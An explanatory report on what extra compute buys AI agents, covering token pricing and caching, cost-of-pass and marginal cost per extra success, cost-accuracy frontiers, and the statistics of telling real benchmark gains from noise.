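# What extra compute buys in AI agents: token cost against success rate

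## What an agent spends and what a pass rate counts

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web search, reads the result and calls another, until it stops or its operator stops it. People use agents to repair software, look things up, run office programs and analyse data. Agents often fail, but their operators can usually lower the failure rate by paying for more computation. Ten times the computation sometimes raises the success rate by only a few percentage points, and sometimes by much more. Comparing computation with success rate requires measuring both, and both measurements are harder to interpret for an agent than for an ordinary chatbot.

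### The agent loop and its bill

A language model only turns text into more text. The harness, the software around the model, does the rest, supplying its tools, context and stopping rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. Each call to the model, together with the tool use that follows, is a turn. The loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message. A run is one complete attempt by an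 agent at one task.

Providers charge by the token, the chunk of text in which models read and write. A token is roughly four characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. The price depends on the kind of token. Fresh input is text that the model processes for the first time. Cached input is text that it processed on an earlier turn and whose intermediate results the provider kept, and it costs a small fraction of the fresh rate. Output is the text the model writes. It is the most expensive kind because the model has to generate it one token at a time, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains.

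Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates to work through a problem before it answers or calls a tool. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, users never see these tokens but pay for them as output, and one response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. A response that reaches its length limit while the model is still reasoning can cost money but contain no visible text. OpenAI calculates the charge for a call by multiplying the number of tokens of each kind by the rate for that kind, according to its help pages.

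### Why long runs cost disproportionately more

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the accumulated context on every turn. Suppose a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of tool results and model output. The model reads 10,000 input tokens on the first turn, 12,000 on the second and 108,000 on the fiftieth, for a total of 2.95 million. In a run of 100 turns, the total is 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as many tokens for twice the turns.

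On these assumptions, a run of T turns reads 10,000T + 1,000T(T − 1) tokens. The first term is the opening prompt, sent T times. The second is everything the run has added since, and it is larger in any run of more than eleven turns. With steady additions, input grows with the square of the number of turns, which makes the growth quadratic rather than "exponential", as Bai and colleagues call it.

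In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) examined 3.1 million agent calls by engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, and found that the median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. Bai and colleagues found that agents on coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, again mainly because of re-sent context.

Caching removes most of the expense. When a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate states for each token, and a provider can store those states and reuse them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. According to OpenAI's caching guide, a change anywhere in the prompt prevents reuse of everything after it. An agent's prompt normally grows only at its end, so nearly all of it can be reused. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents, cache reads made up 94–98%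 of all input tokens.

In late November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave the price of GPT-6.2 Astra per million tokens as $8 for fresh input, $10 for input that OpenAI also writes to the cache for at least 30 minutes, $0.40 for cached input and $40 for output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists similar prices for the company's strongest generally available model for technical work: $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads. The table applies the Astra rates to the example, assuming that each input token enters the cache once and every later turn reads it from there, and that the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each turn adds.

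| | 50 turns | 100 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens read | 2.95 million | 10.9 million | 3.7 |
| Input cost without caching | $23.60 | $87.20 | 3.7 |
| Input cost with caching | $2.22 | $6.36 | 2.9 |
| Cache reads within that cost | $1.14 | $4.28 | 3.8 |
| Output cost | $1.00 | $2.00 | 2.0 |

Caching cuts the input bill by more than 90%, but the bill still grows faster than the length of the run. Bolin notes that cache hits make the work of sampling the model linear in the length of the conversation. The charge grows faster than that because the provider bills a small fee for every cached token on every turn. In the example, cache reads rise from 35% of the whole bill at fifty turns to 51% at a hundred. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports the same trend in two collections of recorded runs. As context length grew, cache reads rose from 13%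 to 53% of total cost in one collection and from 30% to 73% in the other.

The saving is also easy to lose, because changing the tool list or the model in the middle of a run will eliminate it. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents' costs, points out that a new model can't use the old one's stored states, so it must process the entire context from scratch. At turn fifty of the example, this raises the cost of input from $0.06 to $1.08. Any scheme that hands a half-finished task from a cheap model to an expensive one incurs this kind of charge.

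Shortening the context can add costs too. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, which makes all later turns cheaper but means the changed part is no longer cached. The agent may also need what the harness removed. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the missing material.

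### Ways to spend more on a task

The simplest way to spend more is to use a larger or more expensive model. Every token rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is four times the rate for GPT-6.2 Sol, so a run that uses the same tokens costs four times as much. But different models rarely use the same number of tokens. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same set of software repairs, so the price per token is only a rough guide to the price of a task.

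Most current models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though a given model may not offer all of them. The price per token is the same at every level, but higher levels cost more because the model produces more tokens. By default, some models keep earlier reasoning in the context, where it takes up room on later turns.

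An operator can instead let the agent run longer by raising the token budget (the most tokens a run may use before the harness cuts it off) or the limit on turns. Late turns use the most tokens. In the example, the model reads 208,000 tokens on the hundredth turn, about twenty times as many as on the first.

Repeated attempts avoid that escalation because each one starts again from a short context. Two 50-turn runs read a total of 5.9 million tokens, compared with 10.9 million for a single 100-turn run. However, the second attempt starts without any of the information gathered in the first. Repeated attempts also require a verifier, such as a test suite, to identify which attempt succeeded.

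Finally, several agents can work at once, usually with a lead agent that divides the task among subagents. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand, and each one adds to the token bill. OpenAI's "pro" mode, available on some of its models, is a related option that applies more model work to a single request. OpenAI charges for all of that work at its ordinary token rates.

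Operators combine these options, so "ten times the compute" can mean ten short attempts, one very long run or a model that costs ten times as much. The natural unit for comparison is therefore the configuration, a particular combination of model, harness, reasoning effort and budget that an evaluator prices and scores together.

### What a pass rate counts

Evaluators score a configuration by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading each one. The pass rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, so careful evaluators run each task several times.

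Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines two common metrics for repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time therefore has a pass@3 of 98% and a pass^3 of 42%. With ten attempts, pass@k rises to almost 100% and pass^k falls below 6%. Pass@k is useful to a programmer who has tests and can discard the failures, and pass^k to a company whose customers each expect the agent to work the first time.

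An agent's average pass rate on a benchmark doesn't determine how much repeated attempts will help, because that depends on how its successes are distributed across tasks. For example, an agent might average 50% on each of two benchmarks. On the first, it has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass@3, the chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, is 87.5%. On the second, it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, so its pass@3 is 50%, and more attempts won't raise it.

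Cost comparisons also depend on which of these success rates is used. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of models across harnesses, includes both best-of-four and mean-of-four scores. A best-of-four score takes four runs, so a fair comparison includes the cost of all four. Cost-of-pass divides the cost of one attempt by the single-attempt success rate.

The grader determines whether a run counts as a success. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database. For software tasks, the grader is usually code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in public Python projects, accepts a fix only if it makes the failing tests pass and doesn't break any other tests. Open-ended work, such as a research report, generally needs grading by a second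 language model with a written rubric or by a human expert. Model graders are flexible, but their grades for the same work vary, and human graders are slow and expensive.

Graders make mistakes, and extra compute won't help an agent pass a task whose grader rejects correct work. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, showed that an agent can fail because the tests expect a file in a location that the task never specifies. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a customer-service task about a flight booking after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. According to Anthropic, when a frontier model scores zero over many attempts, the cause is more likely a broken task than an incapable model.

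### Why a score belongs to a configuration

An agent's score depends on its harness as well as its model, though published results usually credit the score to the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as real advances in models. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business operations, compares ten models in five harnesses each, under two tool packages. The gap between a model's best and worst harness ranged from 3.5 to 15.4 points.

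*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, finds that the choice of model affects scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, its statistical analysis puts the spread between the best and worst model at 0.451 units of raw score and the spread between the best and worst harness at 0.087. The two findings are compatible, because the model spread depends on how unequal the tested models are, and the analysis gives each harness one average effect, so a harness that helps one model and hinders another will seem to do almost nothing. *When Agents Fail* documents this kind of cancellation and finds that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark. The harness is probably secondary when choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but it could account for all of a few-point gain that might otherwise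 be credited to extra compute.

Reasoning effort creates the same difficulty. In Anthropic's results for the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% at "xhigh" effort and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 41.1% at medium effort, so the two results differ in effort setting as well as model. Token use also depends on the configuration, and using more tokens does not always come with a higher score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a public terminal benchmark where one model scored 57.8% in one harness and 52.1% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

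## Measures that set cost against success

Suppose an operator can send tasks down a cheap path, which costs $1 a task and passes 70% of the time, or an expensive path, which costs $10 a task and passes 75% of the time. For 100 tasks, the operator can pay $100 for 70 successes or $1,000 for 75. The table summarises these numbers with six measures, which give very different impressions of the expensive path because each captures something different.

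| Measure | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Success at fixed spending | How much success does a given budget buy? | At $10 a task, 75% against 70% |
| Spending for a fixed success rate | What is the least I can pay to reach a target? | $1 for 70%, $10 for 75% |
| Cost-of-pass | What does a success cost on average? | $1.43 against $13.33 |
| Marginal cost per extra success | What does each success added by the upgrade cost? | $180 |
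| Slope of the capability curve | How much does multiplying the compute add? | 5 points for ten times the spending |
| Value net of cost | Which path leaves me better off? | The cheap one, unless a success is worth more than $180 |

### Fixed budgets and fixed targets

For most published scores, evaluators give every agent roughly the same budget and report the pass rates. This is easy to understand, but the result depends on the budget. At $1 a task, the expensive path can't run. At $10, it scores five points higher than the cheap path, which leaves $9 unspent that might have paid for more attempts. Some evaluators raise the budget until the pass rate stops improving and report the score there. This works only if the rate levels off, and the score doesn't show how much the last few points cost.

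The opposite approach is to fix the success rate and find the lowest spending that reaches it. This is useful for measuring how fast a given capability is getting cheaper. However, a small change in the target can greatly change the answer. If the operator has to use one path for every task, a target of 70% costs $1 a task and a target of 71% costs $10. Neither path reaches 80%, so the measure gives no answer for that target.

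### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines cost and success rate by dividing C, the expected cost of one attempt at a problem, by R, the probability that the attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs 1/R of them on average to get its first success, so C/R is the expected cost of one correct solution. In the example, this is $1/0.70 = $1.43 for the cheap path and $10/0.75 = $13.33 for the expensive one.

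The definition applies to one problem at a time. If a model can never solve a problem, R is zero and the cost-of-pass is infinite, which makes the average over the whole benchmark infinite too. Erol and colleagues avoid this by adding a human expert to the available options, taking the cheapest option for each problem and then averaging. With OpenAI's o1 as the only model available besides the expert, a correct answer on the AIME, a mathematics competition, cost $2.85. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B it cost $15.33, because the expert had to answer most of the problems. For adding two-digit numbers, however, o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small model. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the example shows why one average across different kinds of task can be a poor guide to any single kind.

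Evaluators of agents often use a simpler, pooled version. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) divides the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, by the number of successful runs, so an agent gets no credit for failing cheaply. But pooling hides the tasks that an agent can never do. If the cheap path always solves the same 70 of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 30, the pooled figure is still $1.43, even though retrying those 30 would never work.

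### Retries need a verifier

Cost-of-pass reflects what an operator would actually pay per success only if the operator can recognise a failure and try again. With a test suite, the operator can easily run the cheap path, check the result and pay for a second attempt only if the first fails. If attempts are independent and checking is free, a limit of two attempts costs $1.30 a task on average and succeeds 91% of the time. A limit of three costs $1.39 and succeeds 97.3% of the time. The expensive path is then very poor value, as its cost-of-pass suggests.

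Without a verifier, the operator receives 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and doesn't know which 30. A second attempt produces another answer of unknown quality. $1.43 is still the correct average, but no longer the price of completing a particular task. The expensive path may then be the only way to get the extra five points.

Many real cases fall between these, because somebody can check the work but has to be paid for it. If each check costs k dollars, the cost-of-pass becomes (C + k)/R. With a $20 check, the cheap path costs $30 per success and the expensive one $40, so the expensive path costs a third more instead of more than nine times as much. At $125 a check, both paths cost $180 per success, and if checks cost more than that, the expensive path is cheaper. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for security operations, includes the staff time needed to prompt a model and check its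 output. It assumes that after a wrong answer, the operator does the entire task by hand and may also pay a penalty for rework.

The assumption about retries also affects what cost-of-pass can show about other ways of spending. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer wins, rarely justified its cost. This is partly arithmetic. Five votes cost five times as much as one answer, so they lower a model's cost-of-pass only if they raise its success rate more than fivefold, which is impossible if the model succeeds at least 20% of the time with one answer. But people use voting largely where they have no verifier, and the relevant comparison there is with a single unchecked answer.

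Minimising cost divided by success rate can still be the right rule when repetition is built into the system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a long task into very small steps, samples each step repeatedly and takes a vote. The expected cost of the whole task then grows in proportion to the cost of a sample divided by the success rate per step, and the paper recommends choosing the model with the lowest ratio. According to the paper, small models should do well by this rule because each step is so easy.

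### The price of each extra success

The marginal cost per extra success is the difference in cost between two configurations divided by the difference in their success rates:

(C₂ − C₁)/(R₂ − R₁) = ($10 − $1)/(0.75 − 0.70) = $180.

The expensive path's cost-of-pass of $13.33 does not show the $180 marginal cost because it averages the bill over all 75 successes. Seventy of those successes were available for $1.43 each, and the other five cost $180 each. Cost-of-pass is also a marginal cost, but measured against doing nothing, which costs $0 and never succeeds. It can help an operator decide whether to use an agent at all, but an operator who already has the cheap path needs the $180 figure.

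The same thing happens with real agents. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of failures in computer systems. Its best configuration for accuracy per dollar was right 85.6% of the time, for about five cents a case. Its most accurate configuration, which used the model Sol at "xhigh" reasoning effort, was right 88.9% of the time, for about 26 cents a case. The cost-of-pass, or average cost per correct diagnosis, rose only from about 6 cents to 29, but each extra correct diagnosis cost more than $6, about a hundred times the cheaper configuration's average. The gain was three cases out of 90, so it may be partly noise. An agent with the model Luna was right 68.9% of the time for under one cent a case, and moving from it to the five-cent configuration cost only 24 to 30 cents per extra correct diagnosis.

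An upgrade can also cost less per extra success than the existing system costs per success on average. *FilingLoop* (2026) compared a fixed system of agents for revising corporate disclosures with one that evolved as it worked. The evolving system cost $139.08 more over the whole set of tasks, or $0.62 for each extra requirement it met. The fixed system cost about $1.61 per requirement met, so the upgrade lowered the average to about $1.48. The figure again depends on the unit of success, since the same $139.08 comes to $1.20 for each extra reviewer comment fully resolved.

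Marginal figures are sensitive to error when the differences are small. *FilingLoop* divides by a large number of additional successes, but when the gain is only one or two points, a small error in it can double or halve the result. An unrecorded cost can distort the result just as much. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents that store information between tasks, ranked memory designs by success points gained per additional dollar. One design scored about 17,300 points per dollar when its memory-extraction step was free. When a language model did the extraction and the study counted those calls, the score fell to 4,839.

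### The slope of the capability curve

A capability curve shows success rate as a function of the compute allowed. Researchers often plot compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. The slope is then the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in compute. Unlike a single score, the curve shows whether more compute still helps.

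If the two paths in the example lie on one straight line of this kind, the success rate at a spending of x dollars is 70 + 5 log₁₀(x) per cent. Each tenfold increase in spending adds five points but costs ten times as much as the one before. Going from $1 to $10 costs $180 per extra success, and going from $10 to $100 would cost $1,800. These figures are averages, because along a straight line on a logarithmic chart the cost of an extra success rises in proportion to spending. At a spending of x dollars, one more dollar adds about 2.17/x points, so an extra success costs about $46 when x is $1 and $460 when x is $10.

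Two points aren't enough to establish that the curve is straight, and a fitted line shouldn't be extended far past the data. If extended, this one reaches 100% at $1 million a task. If the expensive path uses a different model, the line also mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the budget. An evaluator can record the agent's progress at each level of spending in one long run, or start separate runs with different budgets. The results may differ, since an agent that knows it has little to spend may work differently from one that gets interrupted. A related measure, the expenditure horizon, compares the curve with the equivalent curve for humans and finds the largest budget at which the agent still matches a person.

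### The cost-accuracy frontier and the random mix

An evaluator comparing more than two configurations can plot each one's cost against its success rate. The cost-accuracy frontier consists of the configurations that no other configuration beats on both. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) used such plots to argue that agent evaluations must control for cost, and later work on the subject largely builds on their paper.

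Kapoor and colleagues re-tested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with simple baselines. One baseline, called warming, asked a model for a solution up to five times, raising the randomness of its output at each attempt and stopping when the code passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the best published agent. Two of the agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than warming, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more. The agents' designers had credited features such as planning and reflection for results that plain retrying could match. Retrying worked partly because HumanEval supplies tests, so the result doesn't carry over to tasks without a verifier. HumanEval is also far easier than current agent benchmarks, and Kapoor and colleagues suggested that the complex methods might help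 on harder problems. Still, any costly agent needs comparing with a simple method given the same budget.

An operator can mix two configurations at random. Suppose the cheap one costs $1 per task and succeeds 70% of the time, while the expensive one costs $10 and succeeds 75% of the time. If the operator sends a random fraction q of tasks to the expensive configuration and the rest to the cheap one, the average cost is $1 + $9q and the average success rate is 70% + 5q points. As q goes from 0 to 1, the mix covers every point on the straight line between the two configurations. At q = 0.5, the success rate is 72.5% and the average cost is $5.50 per task.

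If a vendor offers an agent that passes 72% of tasks for $5.50, it succeeds more often than the cheap path and costs less than the expensive one, so neither beats it on both counts. But sending a random 40% of tasks to the expensive path and the rest to the cheap one achieves the same 72% for $4.60. At $5.50, the new agent is worth having only if it lies above the line, which means passing more than 72.5%. For this reason Kapoor and colleagues included random mixes in their frontier, and GPT-4 without any agent software fell off it. A random mix requires no knowledge of which tasks are hard, so it is a natural minimum standard for any scheme meant to identify them. Its results are averages over many tasks, however, and someone with a single important task gets one path or the other.

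Health economists use the same reasoning to compare treatments and screening programmes. They call the marginal cost the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, and an option is "weakly dominated" if a combination of two others is both cheaper and more effective. *Costs and Projected Effect of a Federally Qualified Health Center–Based Mailed Colorectal Cancer Screening Program in Texas* removes dominated options, then compares each remaining one with the next least costly. That comparison matters for agents too. If a third path passes 74% for $3, it costs $50 per extra success over the cheap path. The expensive path then costs $7 more than the third path for one more percentage point, which is $700 per extra success rather than the $180 found by comparing it with the cheap path alone.

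### Value net of cost

The frontier removes bad options but can't choose among the good ones. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose doing that by putting everything in dollars. Their score for a model on one query is

−(C + λ_L L + λ_E E + λ_A A),

where C is the cost of the query and L is the time it takes. E is 1 if the model makes an error and A is 1 if it declines to answer, and otherwise they are 0. Each λ is a price, the amount that the user would pay to avoid a second of delay, an error or a missing answer. The best model is the one with the highest average score.

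In the example, with no charge for delay, the cheap path's expected total is $1 + 0.30λ_E and the expensive path's is $10 + 0.25λ_E. They are equal when an error costs $180, which is also the marginal cost per extra success. If an error costs $50, the cheap path is $6.50 cheaper per task, and if it costs $500, the expensive path is $16 cheaper. Charging for delay can raise the threshold considerably. If the expensive path takes 20 minutes longer and each minute costs $1, it is the better choice only when an error costs more than $580. Zellinger and Thomson found a similar effect on difficult mathematics problems. Reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent if delay was free, but that threshold rose to $10 when delay cost $10 a minute.

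This is the only one of the six measures that is enough by itself to decide what to buy, but it requires a price for mistakes, which many users don't know. They can still compute the best choice for a range of prices and see whether it changes. The formula also assigns the same cost to every error, whether a verifier catches it or it reaches a customer.

### Tokens, dollars, GPU-hours and elapsed time

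All six measures need a unit of cost, and the ranking of two configurations can depend on which one the evaluator picks.

Token counts are easy to collect and don't change when a provider changes its prices. They work fairly well for comparisons within one model and harness. Agarwal and colleagues found that even across a whole company with shared tools, engineers ranked almost identically by token count and by charges. Between models, token counts can be badly misleading. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), an agent running on a large model used 41,532 to 43,617 tokens a task, at a cost of 3.5 to 4.1 cents. At the small model's price per token, those runs would have cost 0.6 to 0.7 cents, about the same as the small model's runs. Token counts alone would therefore make the large model seem to add almost nothing to the cost, when it cost about six times as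 much. The large model was still good value by the standards of the earlier examples, since with one version of the agent's instructions it raised the success rate by 26.7 points, at roughly 12 cents per extra success.

Weighting tokens by kind is a partial remedy. *Context Has a Price* calculates cost as U + cC + pO, where U, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. At the late-2026 rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, c is 0.05 and p is 5, so one output token costs as much as a hundred cached ones. Leaving out the cached rate can distort an agent's cost-of-pass. *Efficient Agents* (2025), an early paper applying that measure to agents, used a single price for all input and another for output.

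Users pay in dollars, so dollars are the right unit for a buying decision. They are less suitable for tracking scientific progress, because prices fall over time and differ between providers. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that researchers comparing models can reasonably control for training compute, while developers choosing a product should use current dollar costs. They warn developers against substitutes such as the number of active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process each token. Mistral had used that number to present its models as economical. On one hosting service in June 2024, Mixtral 8x7B cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B, although the two have about the same number of active parameters.

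GPU-hours, the time a task occupies the processors, measure the physical resource more directly. They largely determine the bill for an organisation that runs its own models. But customers of a closed model usually can't see them, and an hour on one generation of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another.

Elapsed time matters when somebody is waiting, and it can change independently of cost. Ten attempts in parallel cost ten times as much as one but take about as long as the slowest of them. In the million-step system, the number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the task. This raises the cost but not the time, because the votes can run in parallel. In *FilingLoop*, the evolving system took slightly longer per task, 74.11 minutes against 71.85, but met more requirements per hour of agent work.

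### How a lower price per token can mean a higher bill

Buyers often compare models by their listed prices per token. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, tested how well those prices predict actual cost. They ran eight models on nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and compared every pair of models on every set. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. For example, the combined listed price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens was $3.50 for Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 for GPT-5.2, but running all the questions cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2.

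The main cause of these reversals, in which the supposedly cheaper model costs more, was the number of reasoning tokens. On one competition problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used around 500 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000, so Gemini, the supposedly cheaper model, cost 2.5 times as much. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning, the number of reversals fell by 70%. The cost of a single question was also hard to predict, because the same model could use up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run as on another.

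These questions needed only one response each, with no caching, and the models ran at different reasoning settings. The largest reversal, a factor of 28, compared a model that always reasons with one whose extended reasoning was off. The study also compares the cost of answers whether they are right or wrong, so a reversal alone doesn't make the model with the higher listed price a better buy. But the problem seems to be worse for agents. In a revised version from May 2026, Chen and colleagues added agent tasks and found reversals in 32% of comparisons. One model could take ten times as many turns as another on the same task. Even with the same model and settings, one task took between 7 and 18 turns in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026).

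Caching can also make it more expensive to switch to a model with a lower list price. *TurnCost* points out that a cheaper model that takes over in the middle of a task has to beat the expensive model's cached rate, not its list price. On the first turn after a switch from GPT-6.2 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, reading the same history would cost five times as much with Sol as with Astra, despite Sol's lower list price.

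Using fewer tokens can also raise the bill. Weinberger and Hozez found, as noted earlier, that removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs made an agent 6.8% more expensive (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 11.3%). They gave Claude Code 103 programming tasks, with and without software that compresses tool outputs, and compared the actual charges over 712 runs of each version. The agent's success rate didn't change detectably, and its cost per successful run rose by about 5%.

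Compression could save only about 1.3% of the cost of a run, because it removed 38.4% of tool outputs, which accounted for only about 3.3% of that cost. Instructions and tool definitions accounted for about 75%. The average run also grew from 4.46 turns to 4.69. Weinberger and Hozez suggest that the agent did extra diagnosis and testing, besides recovering what the compression had removed. Their runs were short, and tool outputs would probably make up more of the cost in a run of a hundred turns. But *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), which deleted parts of coding agents' histories, also found higher estimated costs, because deletion broke the cache. An estimate that charged every input token at the same rate would have left out this effect.

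A measure that divides successes by tokens can favour a system that solves fewer tasks. In a separate test by Weinberger and Hozez on 40 programming tasks, compression cut billable tokens by 73%. The model solved two tasks with the full text and one with the compressed text, so compression nearly doubled the successes per million tokens despite halving the total. In a further test on 29 tasks, which also gave the model exact copies of the relevant code, compression made each attempt 17% cheaper. But the model solved two tasks, down from five with the full text, so each solved task cost about twice as much. The numbers are too small to establish how much compression harms success, but they show that cheaper attempts can raise the cost per solved task.

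## Telling a real gain from noise

The running example treats success rates of 70% and 75% as known, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate them from a limited set of tasks, using agents whose results change from run to run. A gain of a few points is often smaller than the error in those estimates, and the costs are uncertain too.

### The margin of error of a pass rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. If an agent attempts each of n tasks once and passes a fraction p of them, the standard error of its pass rate is

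SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For a pass rate of 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points, so the interval runs from about 66% to 74%. Halving its width would take four times as many tasks.

### How many tasks a small gain requires

Suppose an upgrade really does raise the pass rate from 70% to 73%. If the evaluator tests the two configurations on separate samples of tasks, both estimates contribute error, and the number of tasks needed for each configuration is

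n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²,

where δ is the size of the gain. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ, which statisticians call 80% power. The first factor is then 7.85, and n is 7.85 × (0.210 + 0.197)/0.03², or about 3,550 tasks per configuration.

Running both configurations on the same tasks is much more efficient. Tasks that both pass or both fail don't help to show which is better, so the random error comes only from the share of tasks, d, on which exactly one succeeds. For small gains, the requirement is approximately

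n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d/δ².

If the two configurations disagree on a tenth of the tasks, detecting a three-point gain with 80% power takes 7.85 × 0.1/0.03², or about 870 tasks. In that case, the upgrade would solve 6.5% of all tasks where the cheaper configuration fails, and fail on 3.5% where the cheaper one succeeds. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a one-point gain at the same rate of disagreement would take about 7,850. With 500 shared tasks, the smallest gain detectable with 80% power is about four points.

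The five-point gain in the running example would have an interval of roughly 2.2 to 7.8 points under those conditions. The marginal cost, estimated at $180 per extra success, could therefore be from about $115 to $400.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports paired comparisons on 642 software tasks. The model Kimi K3 scored 1.7 percentage points higher in the OpenCode harness than in the Pi harness, solving 17 tasks only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. In a third harness, mini-swe-agent, the model scored 1.6 points higher than in Pi, but the split was 20 to 10, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance 10% of the time. The two gains are almost the same size, but only the first is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

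Even these calculations may understate the uncertainty, because they assume the tasks are independent, yet all 642 come from 11 software projects. An agent that handles one project badly may fail many of that project's tasks for the same reason. Miller found that accounting for such grouping could triple the standard error on reading tests with several questions per passage.

### What repeated runs can fix

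Some of the error comes from the choice of tasks and some from the agent's inconsistency. With K runs per task, Miller's formula for the variance of the pass rate, which is the square of its standard error, is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n,

where x is an agent's true success probability on a task and σ² is the variance between its runs on that task. Extra runs reduce only the second term. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two runs per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond that, the evaluator needs more tasks.

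In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this inconsistency by running twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 runs in total. With nothing changed between repetitions, a configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so testing each configuration once could easily show a two-point improvement that doesn't exist. At the median level of variation, they calculate, detecting a two-point gain takes nine repetitions of the whole benchmark per configuration (4,500 runs), and detecting a one-point gain takes 36 (18,000 runs). These figures apply only to those 500 tasks, and a claim about similar tasks would also have to account for sampling error from the choice of tasks.

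Setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the variation between runs, because the software and hardware that run the model still introduce tiny differences. Two runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

An operator with one important task faces even more noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of harness and model. Results varied more between runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings, and telling the harnesses apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model gave clearly better results on average, but the smaller model won 28% of comparisons between single runs. Keeping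 the best of three runs reliably improved the result, so getting a good program takes far fewer runs than finding out which agent is better.

### Most steps along the frontier are unresolved

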